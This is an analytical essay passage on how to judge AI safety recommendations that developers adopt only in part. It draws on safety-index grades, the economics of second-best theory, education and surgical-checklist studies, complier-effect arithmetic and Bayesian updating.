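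The overall grades hardly register this. Anthropic had a C+ in the winter 2025 edition and still had one in summer 2026, even though it dropped its promise to pause in between. It also had the best grade of all for its safety framework, while one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be right, since Anthropic's framework may still be the most detailed one available. But a reader who followed only the grades would have missed the change. (The institute also added two indicators and one reviewer between editions, so the comparison is slightly rough.)

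The index's trustworthiness depends partly on who produced it. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is a political position rather than a safety practice. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because those companies' customers add the safety controls.

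This is a reason to be cautious about the grades, particularly for existential safety, where reviewers with different views about AI risk might have graded quite differently. It matters less for the finding on pause pledges, because the institute published its evidence and cited the companies' own documents, so anyone can compare the versions. The earlier study of twelve frameworks had also reported weakened commitments, two months before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

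The Future of Life Institute had to rely heavily on the companies' own reports to assess what they do in practice. It says that it cannot verify these reports independently and has to assume they are true. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had implemented most of their frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind described implementation as in progress, two years after the Seoul summit. The institute did not try to assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues recorded their lowest scores on the same subject.

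The survey did produce some detail that a yes-or-no score would miss. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only "after some period of broad internal use" of the model. Outside testing at that point still comes before release, as the White House commitments asked, but too late to protect against dangers from internal use.

### How little anyone has checked

Almost all of this evidence comes from documents and from what companies choose to report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks have been limited so far because most of the frameworks are recent, little information is public, and there are no standardised external audits. The report also identifies gaps in the evidence on how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments and what keeps them from complying fully.

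There may be less research than the number of citations suggests. The November update *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited one study as evidence that companies had kept earlier promises inconsistently, doing best on provenance and worst on weight security. This matches the findings of Wang and colleagues. The ranking holds up, because provenance still comes first, at 84%, among the eight companies that make audio or image models. But the update presents the results as a measure of how far companies fulfilled their commitments, without the warning that undisclosed practices scored zero.

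An outside reviewer with access to a company's records could do better. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews because it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission them. Under Anthropic's April 2026 policy, a reviewer will check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. In the policy's words, the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could confirm that Anthropic ran a required test and reported the results, but it might not establish whether the test was any good.

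Illinois has written a similar check into law. SB 315 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. These audits should provide much better evidence on the second gap than anyone has now. They will help less with the other two, because the developer still writes the framework. If its shortened policy met the law's minimum requirements, the company in the example could pass its 2026 audit on that point without changing anything it does.

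## How weakening a measure changes its effect

The company that did two of the five things recommended to it scored 40% for fidelity, but it may have gained 40% of the benefit, nearly all of it, or none.

Whether a weakened measure's failure counts against the theory behind it depends on how much effect the weakened version should have had. Suppose a recommender predicts that a measure will prevent ten of the 20 serious misuse incidents that happen each year. Developers adopt half of it, and the next year there are 20 incidents again. This result counts against the theory if half the measure should have prevented about five incidents, but not if half was never going to prevent any. Anyone who blames dilution for the failure therefore has to explain how the measure's effect depends on adoption.

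### Four shapes

Let a be the share of a recommendation that an adopter takes up, from 0 to 1, and let E(a) be the resulting effect as a share of the full effect.

In the simplest case, the effect is proportional to adoption, so E(a) = a. For example, a developer that sells ten models might agree to add a filter against questions about making pathogens, but add it to only six. If users are spread evenly across the models and don't switch, the filter will stop about 60% of the dangerous answers it would have stopped on all ten.

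A determined attacker would switch to one of the other four models. Against that attacker the measure has a threshold T, with E(a) = 0 if a is below T and E(a) = 1 otherwise. Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service probably has a threshold too. A company that closes nine of the ten routes to its weights will still lose them if the service finds the tenth. Against an amateur who knows only three of the routes, the threshold is much lower.

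Many safety measures consist of parts that are each useful only if the others work. The effect of such a measure is the product of the quality of each part, E = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. For example, a testing rule might have five steps: testers detect a danger, their report reaches the people in charge, those people hold the model back, engineers build safeguards, and the safeguards withstand attack after release. If each step succeeds in 80% of cases, the rule has 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its full effect, although a scorecard that averaged the steps would show 80%.

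An uneven policy with the same average does worse. Three perfect steps and two at 50% give 25%, and four perfect steps with the fifth missing give nothing. A product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal, so under this formula no policy averaging 80% can exceed 33%.

The formula assumes that the steps fail independently. If the same fifth of cases went wrong at every step, perhaps because one rushed team handled them all, the effect would be 80%. If each step failed on a different fifth, no case would pass all five. Parts can also back one another up, so that only one needs to work. Five independent filters that each stop 80% of attacks together stop 99.97%. Removing one lowers that to 99.84%, which lets through five times as many attacks.

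Finally, a measure can do harm when it is only partly adopted. METR, for example, worries that cautious developers might slow down while careless ones rush ahead. Let a be the share of leading developers that agree to slow down. A simple formula for the net effect of the agreement is E(a) = a − c × a(1 − a), where c is the damage done when careless developers take the lead. The second term is largest when half the developers have slowed down and is zero when all of them have. If c is 2, the agreement does more harm than good until half the developers have joined.

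| Shape | 25% adopted | 50% adopted | 80% adopted | Fully adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 25% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Threshold at 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Five complementary steps, each at this quality | 0.1% | 3% | 33% | 100% |
| Harmful when partial (c = 2) | −12.5% | 0% | 48% | 100% |

A measure's theory of change often gives a good idea of how its effect will change as it is weakened. When the steps depend on one another, their effects tend to multiply, so weakening one step also reduces what the others achieve. When an opponent searches for gaps, the measure has little effect below some threshold of strength. When rivals gain from an adopter's restraint, partial adoption can be harmful. Real packages of measures usually combine these patterns.

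### The theory of the second best

Economists have a general result about falling short of an ideal. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered an economy in which nobody could become better off without making someone else worse off. This requires, among other things, that for every pair of goods the rate at which consumers will swap one for the other equals the rate at which producers can switch between them. Suppose a monopoly breaks this condition for one pair, and nobody can remove the monopoly. It seems natural to keep the condition everywhere else. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that this is not a safe rule. Once a constraint prevents one condition from holding, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". (The Paretian conditions are the ones that define the ideal.)

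*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) separates the mathematics from the economics. The problem is to maximise F(x₁, …, xₙ) within the limit G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the changes in F and G when xᵢ rises slightly. At the ideal, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every i. If the first of these conditions is forced to fail, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ with k different from 1, the other conditions for a maximum become Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ × Bᵢ, where Bᵢ is a correction factor. The original conditions are still right only where Bᵢ equals 1, which happens only under restrictive "separability" conditions that limit how the variables interact.

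*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives an example of an economy with three equally important goods, one of which carries a 10% tax that cannot be changed. The best tax on a second good is about 4.6%, not zero. Abolishing any tax of up to 9.6% on that second good makes people worse off, even though the economy then looks more like the untaxed ideal. Roughly, the fixed tax pushes buyers away from the first good, and without a small tax on the second, too many of them would switch to it.

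Something similar can happen with a safety package. Suppose the ideal package combines strong protection for model weights with full publication of dangerous-capability tests. If the protection is missing, thieves can learn from a detailed report which model can help design a pathogen, and therefore which one to steal. The developer might do better to publish less, even though this would lower its fidelity score.

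As Wiens (2015) points out in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that meeting the remaining conditions does not necessarily give the best remaining outcome. People often read more into the theorem, and Lipsey and Lancaster's own summary stated that the best remaining outcome requires departing from all the other conditions. No one can tell whether a step towards the ideal is an improvement without looking at the particular case. Wiens also notes that the theorem applies when one of the conditions that make up the ideal goes unmet, not whenever the world differs from the ideal theorist's assumptions. A hostile political climate, for example, makes the theorem apply only if it causes part of the package to be left out.

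The theorem does not favour doing nothing, either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policymakers who do not know how markets interact should follow the ideal rule wherever they can. Lipsey replied that Ng's assumptions support leaving everything as it is, and that more realistic assumptions support no general rule. In AI safety, this weakens the arguments of both campaigners who want as much of a package as possible, whatever the parts, and developers who cite interactions between the parts as a reason to adopt none. Both need evidence about the specific parts. The theorem is also no reason to refuse the many safeguards that cost little and help regardless of what else a company does.

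### What studies of delivery found

The largest body of evidence on how effects vary with delivery comes from programs for children and teenagers. *Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) gathered results on 542 programs from 483 studies covered by five earlier meta-analyses and 59 further studies. On average, programs without serious delivery problems had effects at least two to three times as large as the others. In 45 of the 59 further studies, better delivery was associated with better results on at least half of the outcomes measured. In eight of the other 14, delivery may have varied too little between sites for a difference to show.

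Some of the comparisons are cruder than they sound. The threefold figure comes from mentoring programs. Those that monitored delivery had an average effect size of 0.18 (less than a fifth of a standard deviation), compared with 0.06 for those that reported no monitoring. Monitoring is only a rough sign of good delivery. Durlak and DuPre also report that effects could be up to twelve times as large under ideal conditions, based on a statistical projection for 46 drug-prevention programs in which the average effect rose from 0.02 to 0.24. But the projection also assumed that the comparison groups received no similar services, so better delivery accounts for only part of the increase. The ratio is also large partly because the initial effect was close to zero.

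The evidence does not establish a single relationship between how fully a program is implemented and how well it works. Programs often produced good results at around 60% implementation. Few studies reached more than 80%, and none documented 100% for every provider. If these programs had consisted of five equally necessary steps, 60% implementation of each step would have left only about 8% of the effect (0.6⁵). Many of them must have contained parts that were not essential or that could replace one another.

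Other programs seem to have little effect until delivery passes a threshold. In one school reform that Durlak and DuPre describe, students at high risk gained almost nothing at intermediate levels of delivery, but had effect sizes of 0.50 to 0.75 at high levels. *The Effects of Implementation Quality of a School-Based Social and Emotional Well-Being Program* likewise found benefits only where delivery was high-quality. There is also some evidence that the parts of a program can depend on each other, and that weakening one can do harm. In a school mental-health program, students improved on every outcome when teachers delivered the lessons faithfully and the principal supported them, but several outcomes got worse where the principal's support was low.

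In all these comparisons, better-run sites also differ in other ways. A school with an organised principal and experienced teachers will probably deliver a program well, but its pupils might have done better anyway. In *A Conceptual Framework for Studying the Sources of Variation in Program Effects*, M. Weiss, Bloom and Brock (2014) discuss trials of welfare-to-work programs in 59 local offices. The programs' effect on participants' earnings over two years ranged from a loss of $1,412 to a gain of $4,217. Offices that gave clients personal attention did better than average, but so did offices in places with little unemployment. The trials randomly assigned clients, not styles of management, so they measured the size of each office's effect much more reliably than the reasons for it. Only randomly assigning sites to full or weak delivery would deal with this problem directly.

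The same problem would affect any comparison of AI developers. The companies that follow safety advice most closely may also have more money and more safety researchers, so if they have fewer accidents, the advice may be only part of the reason.

### When changing the advice helps

Changing a recommended measure does not always weaken it. Three of the studies that Durlak and DuPre reviewed measured adaptation, the changes staff made to a program while running it, and all three found that it improved results. Durlak and DuPre suggest that local staff know their communities and can fit a program to them, and they criticise researchers for treating every change as a failure of implementation.

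Some parts also turn out not to matter. In a study of anti-bullying programs, only two of the six components were significantly linked to results. In the welfare-to-work trials, close monitoring of clients was associated with worse results, so an office that dropped it might have improved the program while lowering its fidelity score. How well staff do the work can matter more than how closely they follow the plan. In *Quality Matters*, a study of a school curriculum called PATHS, pupils whose teachers taught it better and who responded more to it had fewer behaviour problems a year later. However, the researchers observed each teacher only once.

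AI developers can fairly claim a similar advantage, since they know their systems better than an outside recommender. A company might replace a fixed list of biology questions with a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work, and learn more from it. But a developer that removes a requirement to hold back a model can sell it sooner, while a teacher who shortens a lesson seldom profits if the program fails. Three studies of adaptation in schools and social programs are weak evidence for trusting developers' changes. A reasonable test is whether the developer can state the original part's purpose and show that the replacement serves it.

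### Does each added safeguard help?

People who work on AI risk disagree about which shape describes the problem as a whole. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 about looking for ways to reduce risk at the margin and hoping that scaling policies would improve safeguards incrementally. Karnofsky's example was Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Karnofsky thought Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons without something very like its scaling policy. That is a real benefit from a policy whose harder requirements the company never met, though Karnofsky was unsure that it justified all the effort.

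Karnofsky contrasted this with the idea of a "logistic success curve", on which disaster is almost certain unless developers adopt dramatically better safety measures than any of them is on track to adopt. A logistic curve is S-shaped, and equal improvements multiply the odds of success by the same factor. An improvement that triples the odds raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 50% to 75% in the middle of the curve, but only from 1% to just under 3% near the bottom. Someone who thinks the world is near the bottom will see little value in a modest safeguard, unless it makes much larger ones more likely.

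The disagreement is partly about which danger matters most. Filters against novices who want to make weapons probably reduce risk gradually, because there are many such people and stopping each one helps. Protection against a state's hackers is closer to a threshold, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to reach it within about two years without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree. The hardest case is a highly capable model that pursues its own aims. A partial safeguard might catch an early warning sign, or it might fail completely if the model can get around it.

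The two views also differ less when nobody knows where the threshold lies. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100% adoption, half adoption has a 50% chance of reaching it. The expected effect is then proportional to adoption, even though the actual effect will be all or nothing. To dismiss half measures, a person has to be fairly confident that the threshold is high. That may be right for some dangers, but it needs an argument other than the severity of the catastrophe.

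A developer might test its models, filter dangerous requests and publish its risk assessments, but drop its promise to pause and be unable to keep out state hackers. On the incremental view, the measures it adopted still have value. They also allow a partial test of the theory, because the advice itself is in doubt if the filters stop nobody or testing doesn't lead to better safeguards. On the all-or-nothing view, the developer has left out the parts that mattered. A later disaster would then be an implementation failure and almost no evidence against the full recommendation, and a fall in minor incidents would be almost no evidence for it.

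It is hard to disprove either the view that partial measures bring incremental gains or the view that they achieve nothing. People who expect incremental gains can count any small improvement as a success, even if the main danger is unchanged. The opposing theory may never be tested, since full adoption is rare. A theory of change written down beforehand would address both problems only if it also stated how much effect to expect from half the recommended measures.

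## Finding out whether full adoption would have worked

The safety institute in the opening example can argue that holding the model back would have prevented the harm, but nobody has seen a company follow all of the institute's advice. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the company had adopted the advice in full.

The most reliable way to find out whether full adoption would have worked is to have two organisations carry out the same design and compare the results. If nobody can arrange that, an evaluator can look at what happened when a government made a successful measure compulsory. A weaker method is to correct the results of a partly adopted measure for the adopters who did not comply. The best examples come from schools and hospitals, partly because there are far more of them than frontier AI developers.

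### The same program under two managers

Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. Part of the theory was that teachers who could lose their jobs when their contracts ended had a reason to turn up and teach well. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund such teachers nationally. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) used the pilot phase to test whether the government could achieve the same results as charities had.

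Researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools in Kenya into three groups of 64. Each school in one group got a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, each school in another got one through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, and the control schools got none. The ministry and the charity offered the same contracts on the same timetable. After 17 months, the researchers tested pupils in English and mathematics.

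| | Charity | Government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schools that hired a teacher at some point | 86% | 88% |
| Average months with a teacher in post, out of 17 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Teachers whose school had a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Average delay in paying salaries | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Teachers who thought the union represented them | 15% | 38% |
| Effect on test scores, in standard deviations | 0.18 | 0.02 |

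The charity's teachers raised scores by about as much as contract teachers had in earlier trials, and the government's teachers had no detectable effect. These estimates adjust for how well each school's pupils did before the program. Without that adjustment, the effects are 0.15 and 0.12, and the gap almost disappears. The government's schools started out ahead, so similar final scores meant less improvement. Bold and colleagues looked for signs of tampering or faulty measurement, found none, and concluded that the imbalance was due to chance. That seems right, but in one of their two adjusted analyses the gap is only on the edge of statistical significance.

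The two groups would have had nearly the same fidelity score. The ministry hired teachers for as many schools as the charity did and placed them in the right grades just as often. It was slower to pay them, and late pay was associated with smaller gains in test scores, but the teachers' expectations of permanent jobs may have mattered more. During the experiment, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent jobs. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the experiment, but many of those working for the government seem to have thought it might. Where the experiment's teachers had no contact with the union or the national recruits, the gap between government and charity was about half as large. That comparison was not randomised, so it is only suggestive.

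The finding that contract teachers work is therefore incomplete. They worked under one manager but not, on average, under the government, which used the same contract. Whether the government's result is a theory failure depends on what was recommended. If the advice was to hire teachers on short contracts, the government did so and the theory failed. If the advice was to hire teachers who believe their jobs depend on their work, the government did not fully carry it out.

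A scaling policy could have the same problem, since its forcing function also depends on what staff expect. Two developers could publish the same policy and run the same tests, but if staff at one expected managers to rewrite the policy before it constrained the company, only the other would get the benefit.

Bold and colleagues also varied the design. In half of the schools that got a teacher, they trained the committee of parents and staff that oversees the school to monitor the new teacher. A quarter of the schools paid the teacher more. The government's best results came from schools with training, higher pay and central hiring, where scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations. The national program dropped the training. The most similar version in the experiment, with higher pay and central hiring but no training, had an estimated effect of −0.25 standard deviations, not statistically different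 from zero. Training looks like a core component that the government removed. But each of these two estimates rests on only four schools, so they justify little more than running a larger trial.

This kind of comparison assumes that the better-run version is close to full adoption, but even the charity left posts empty about a quarter of the time. It also assumes that schools do not affect one another, and the national recruitment drive undermined that assumption. The experiment included 128 schools with new teachers, but only one charity and one government. Bold and colleagues warn against concluding that charities generally outperform governments, and point out that Kenya's government successfully took over a deworming program that had started as a trial.

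No one can assign scaling policies to AI developers at random, and with about a dozen developers, chance differences between them could easily hide a policy's effect. One developer could run a smaller experiment on itself, such as giving outside testers early access to a random half of its internal releases and counting the serious faults that staff later discover in each half. This would test one component of a policy, but not whether rivals or lawmakers would follow the developer's example.

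### When a proven measure becomes compulsory

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals around the world in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009). The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the planned operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8% of 3,955 patients afterwards, and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

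Each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its administrators, and the researchers visited every site and told staff where care was falling short. Adoption was still far from complete. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and staff carried out all six for 57% of patients, up from 34% before the project.

Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist with those in the three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations in total. The death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that chance could explain, and the complication rate barely changed (3.86% and 3.82%). From July 2010 onwards, hospitals across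 the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

Ontario's hospitals may not have used the checklist as its designers intended. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, who thought the likely explanation was that the checklist "was not actually used". He argued that when a hospital has to use a checklist, whoever fills in the form will tick every box. In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, Atul Gawande, one of the checklist's designers, similarly compared the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

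Evidence from other places makes this plausible. After a similar mandate, almost all British hospitals reported adopting the checklist, but by Gawande's account, observers found staff following its critical elements in only 9% of cases. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, 93% of patients' charts contained the compulsory form, but staff had ticked every item on only 22%.

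The other possibility is that the checklist was less effective than it seemed. Urbach and colleagues, replying to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), remarked that few of the critics had considered this. Earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Several of the checklist's steps had been standard in North American hospitals for years, so reminding staff to do them could not add much. Simple before-and-after studies, including the one by Urbach and colleagues, are also weak evidence, because care may be improving anyway or the patients may differ between the two periods.

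Gawande also objected that three months of data was too little, especially when so many of the operations were eye surgery and other procedures that rarely kill anyone. This is a fair objection to the claim that the checklist had no effect, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of 3%. That range includes the 18% fall in deaths that Gawande cites from a program in US veterans' hospitals, which included a day of team training. But the data were easily sufficient to detect a halving of deaths. Longer and shorter periods gave similar results, and among patients who stayed in hospital, where deaths are more common, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

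Five years later, the two sides were still arguing in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), where David Urbach and Justin Dimick debated Alex Haynes and Gawande. Haynes and Gawande's strongest evidence came from Scotland, where hospitals had years of support in adopting the checklist. Surgical deaths there fell by 39%, with no similar fall among patients who did not have operations. They also cited South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist program. Urbach and Dimick replied that deaths in the state as a whole had not fallen, and that hospitals able to complete such a program differ in many ways from those that are not.

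Randomised trials have not settled whether the surgical checklist works. The review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* describes a trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where complications fell but deaths did not fall significantly. The researchers excluded the 25.6% of operations in which staff had not complied with the checklist, which may have made it look more effective than it was. A trial of 700 patients in India found fewer deaths with the checklist, but the surgical teams knew which patients were in which group.

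The results from Scotland suggest that the checklist can help where hospitals get enough support, but those from Ontario give good reason to doubt that it halves deaths in a rich country's hospitals. The checklist had already done less well in the 2009 study's four hospitals in high-income countries, one of which was in Toronto. The death rate across the four fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not a statistically significant change.

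Ontario's government had required public reporting. Hospitals complied almost completely, and the requirement had no clear effect on deaths. Anyone who believed that public reporting would be enough should count Ontario as a theory failure, whatever they think of the checklist. The same applies to a law that made AI developers report how often they follow their safety frameworks. If the reports all showed 98% compliance and incidents continued at the same rate, the reporting rule would have failed, but nobody would know whether the frameworks had failed too.

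People who judge a measure by the results of a mandate assume that its early success was real and that the compulsory version is the same measure in similar conditions. The Ontario dispute is about whether either assumption holds. A few observers in a random sample of operating rooms could have settled much of it at the time.

### Correcting for people who do not comply

Evaluators usually begin with the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of offering a measure, whether or not people take it up. The figures of 0.18 and 0.02 from Kenya are intention-to-treat effects because they include schools that never managed to hire a teacher. A government deciding whether to launch a program needs to know this kind of effect, since it can't make everyone comply.

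A recommender usually wants to know how well the measure works for those who follow it. If evaluators have made the offer at random, they can estimate this as

effect among compliers = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Y₁ and Y₀ are the average results with and without the offer, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares who adopt the measure with and without the offer. Compliers are those who adopt the measure if they get the offer and not otherwise.

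Suppose a regulator picks 100 of 200 small AI companies at random and offers them free outside testing. Sixty accept, and none of the other 100 companies gets tested. Over the next year, the 100 companies offered testing have 14 serious incidents and the other 100 have 20, so the offer has prevented six incidents per 100 companies. Only 60% accepted, so the effect among compliers (companies that get tested if offered it) is 6 / 0.6, or ten incidents prevented per 100 compliers.

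Comparing the companies that accepted with the ones that refused gives the wrong answer, because those that accepted were more careful to begin with. Suppose the 60 that accepted had three incidents (5 per 100) and the 40 that refused had 11 (27.5 per 100). Testing then appears to prevent 22.5 incidents per 100 companies. This is more than twice the true figure, because the companies that accepted would have had only about 15 incidents per 100 without testing. Making the offer at random avoids this bias because the group without the offer contains just as many careful companies, on average.

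The formula depends on several assumptions besides the random offer. The offer must affect results only by getting companies to adopt the measure, and it must not deter any company that would otherwise have adopted the measure. One company's choice must not affect another company's results. Each company must also either adopt the measure fully or not at all, because the formula has no category for a company that runs half of the tests. Even if these assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to compliers. It doesn't cover the 40 companies that refused, and a recommender would need an estimate for them to know what universal adoption would do.

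The correction also can't make a measure that had no effect look effective, since zero divided by 0.6 is still zero. When Bold and colleagues looked at how many months each school had actually had a teacher, the estimate for the charity rose slightly, to 0.21, while the estimate for the government stayed at 0.02.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the Ontario dispute, if we assume that the checklist caused the whole fall in deaths and that staff who used it properly were treating typical patients. Deaths fell by about 8%. If proper use cuts deaths by 47%, as in the original study, staff must have used the checklist properly in about 18% of operations. If it cuts deaths by a third, as at the high-income hospitals, the share is about 25%. The British observations make these low shares believable. Even the largest fall compatible with the data, about 20%, implies proper use in no more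 than about 60% of operations if we use the smaller benchmark of one-third. So Ontario's hospitals can't have used the checklist properly 98% of the time and also got the benefits that the first study led people to expect.

Nearly all the assumptions fail for AI developers. The White House and the organisers of the Seoul summit approached particular companies rather than choosing them at random, and those companies decided whether to sign. The signatories probably resemble the 60 careful companies that accepted testing. Developers also affect one another's results by competing and by copying each other's tests.

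The promise may have an effect even if the company never keeps it. It could reassure legislators who would otherwise have passed a law, or encourage a rival to make a similar promise and keep it. METR's theory relied on effects like these, so an evaluator cannot assume they are absent. The outcome that matters most is a catastrophe, and none has happened to adopters or to anyone else, so there is no data for the formula's numerator. Any figure for "the effect of scaling policies on companies that comply" would therefore be a guess.

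### "It was never really tried"

When none of these methods is available, someone whose advice has disappointed can always answer that nobody really tried it. Sometimes that is true, but a person who was never going to give up the theory would say the same thing. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape admitted to "a very strong bias" in favour of surgical checklists and to first thinking that something must be wrong with the Ontario study. This bias doesn't make Leape's explanation wrong, but it is a reason to ask how much a failure of this kind should change anyone's mind.

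Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives an answer. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the theory behind a safety measure is sound. If developers adopt the measure in full, it has a 10% chance of failing if the theory is sound, through bad luck, and a 90% chance if it is unsound. When it does fail, the chance that the theory is sound becomes

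(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

Now suppose developers adopt a diluted version. An unsound theory still fails 90% of the time, but a sound one now fails 70% of the time, because the developers have left so much out. After a failure, the chance that the theory is sound is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 44%

| Adoption | Chance of failure if sound | Chance of failure if unsound | Belief after failure | Belief after success |
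| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Equally likely to be full or diluted | 40% | 90% | 31% | 86% |
| Diluted | 70% | 90% | 44% | 75% |
| Too diluted to have any effect | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The failure of a diluted version lowers the evaluator's belief by six percentage points, compared with 40 for a failure under full adoption. This weak evidence accumulates. After nine independent failures of diluted versions, the evaluator's belief would fall to about 9%, slightly lower than after one failure of the full measure. In practice, the failures are rarely independent. If nine developers all drop the same clause for the same reason, their nine failures provide little more evidence than one.

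The second row describes a case like Ontario, where nobody knows how faithful adoption was. An evaluator who gives even odds to full and diluted adoption should end up at 31%, so the result is still informative when compliance is in doubt. Measuring compliance is worthwhile because it could move the evaluator's belief up to 44% or down to 10%.

In the last column, a diluted success raises belief in the theory from 50% to 75%, a much bigger change than a diluted failure causes, because success is surprising when so much is missing. Anyone who would have counted a success as support for the theory has to count a failure as some evidence against it. The only consistent way to dismiss a diluted failure completely is to take the all-or-nothing view in the bottom row, but then a diluted success would not be evidence for the theory either.

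The checklist's supporters were not entirely consistent about this. In the original study, staff took all six safety steps for barely more than half of the patients, yet supporters still treated the fall in deaths as proof that the checklist worked. By that standard, a failure in Ontario at about the same level of adoption should also count. Leape and Gawande could reply that real use in Ontario was much lower, and they may well be right, but nobody had measured it.

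The conclusion depends heavily on the 70% in the diluted case, which is a judgement about how the measure's effect shrinks as adopters remove parts of it. Anyone who chooses that number after seeing the result can pick one that suits their view, such as 90% for a defender or 10% for a critic. So the recommender should say beforehand how much of the measure must be adopted for the result to count as a test of it.

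An institute that recommends holding back dangerous models could write, for example, that it will consider its advice tested once five leading developers have followed it for two years, with outside auditors confirming that they delayed every model that failed. It could also commit to concluding that the theory was wrong if the delayed models are no safer on release than the ones developers used to ship. The auditors matter because Ontario showed that self-reports are poor evidence of compliance. It also matters that developers might reach the required level of adoption, since a recommender who demands perfect adoption by everyone can always blame a failure on incomplete adoption. For adoption below that level, the institute could publish its own estimate of how likely its advice would be to fail even if the theory were right, and let critics hold it to that number.

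## Locating the step that failed: outside testing and OpenAI's 2026 security incident

An auditor may confirm that a developer released a model it should have held back, but that doesn't tell anyone whether the advice or the developer was at fault. To find out, an evaluator has to follow the measure's theory of change to the point where it broke:

1. Write out the steps from the recommendation to the intended result.
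2. Look for evidence of each step, and mark it as done, not done or unknown.
3. Find the first step that nobody took, or that did not have its expected effect.
4. Check whether the recommendation asked for that step, and whether the adopter's own policy did.

The first step that failed matters most because the steps after it were never properly tested. If nobody at a company read the testers' report, the lack of new safeguards is no evidence that reports don't lead to safeguards. A later step may also fail, so fixing the first does not guarantee success.

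When the first break is a step that nobody took, there are four possible diagnoses.

| Did the recommendation ask for the step? | Did the adopter's policy? | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Lapse by the adopter: implementation failure |
| Yes | No | Diluted adoption: implementation failure |
| No | Yes | Lapse by the adopter, which had promised more than the advice asked |
| No | No | Gap in the advice: theory failure |

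If people took every step and the harm still happened, the theory failed. The company in the opening example belongs in the second row because the institute asked for a duty to hold back failing models, and the company left that duty out of its policy.

No recommendation lists every step, but leaving one out is a serious gap when that step is expensive for the adopter. An institute that asks for tests doesn't need to add that someone should read the results, because reading them takes little effort. Holding back a finished model can cost a developer a great deal of money, so a recommender who leaves that step unstated is assuming that developers will act against their own interest.

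### What the 2023 advice on outside testing asked for

Outside testing was among the most widely supported AI safety measures in 2023. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs well across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 51 who answered, 98% agreed at least somewhat that these companies should have third parties audit their models.

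The statement on audits was one of 50, and it did not cover what a company should do with the results. A separate statement was that a company should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Similarly, in the White House commitments of July 2023, companies agreed to outside testing before release but did not promise to fix or hold back a model because of what the testers found.

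METR asked for more that September, because its proposal also had developers state in advance how they would respond.

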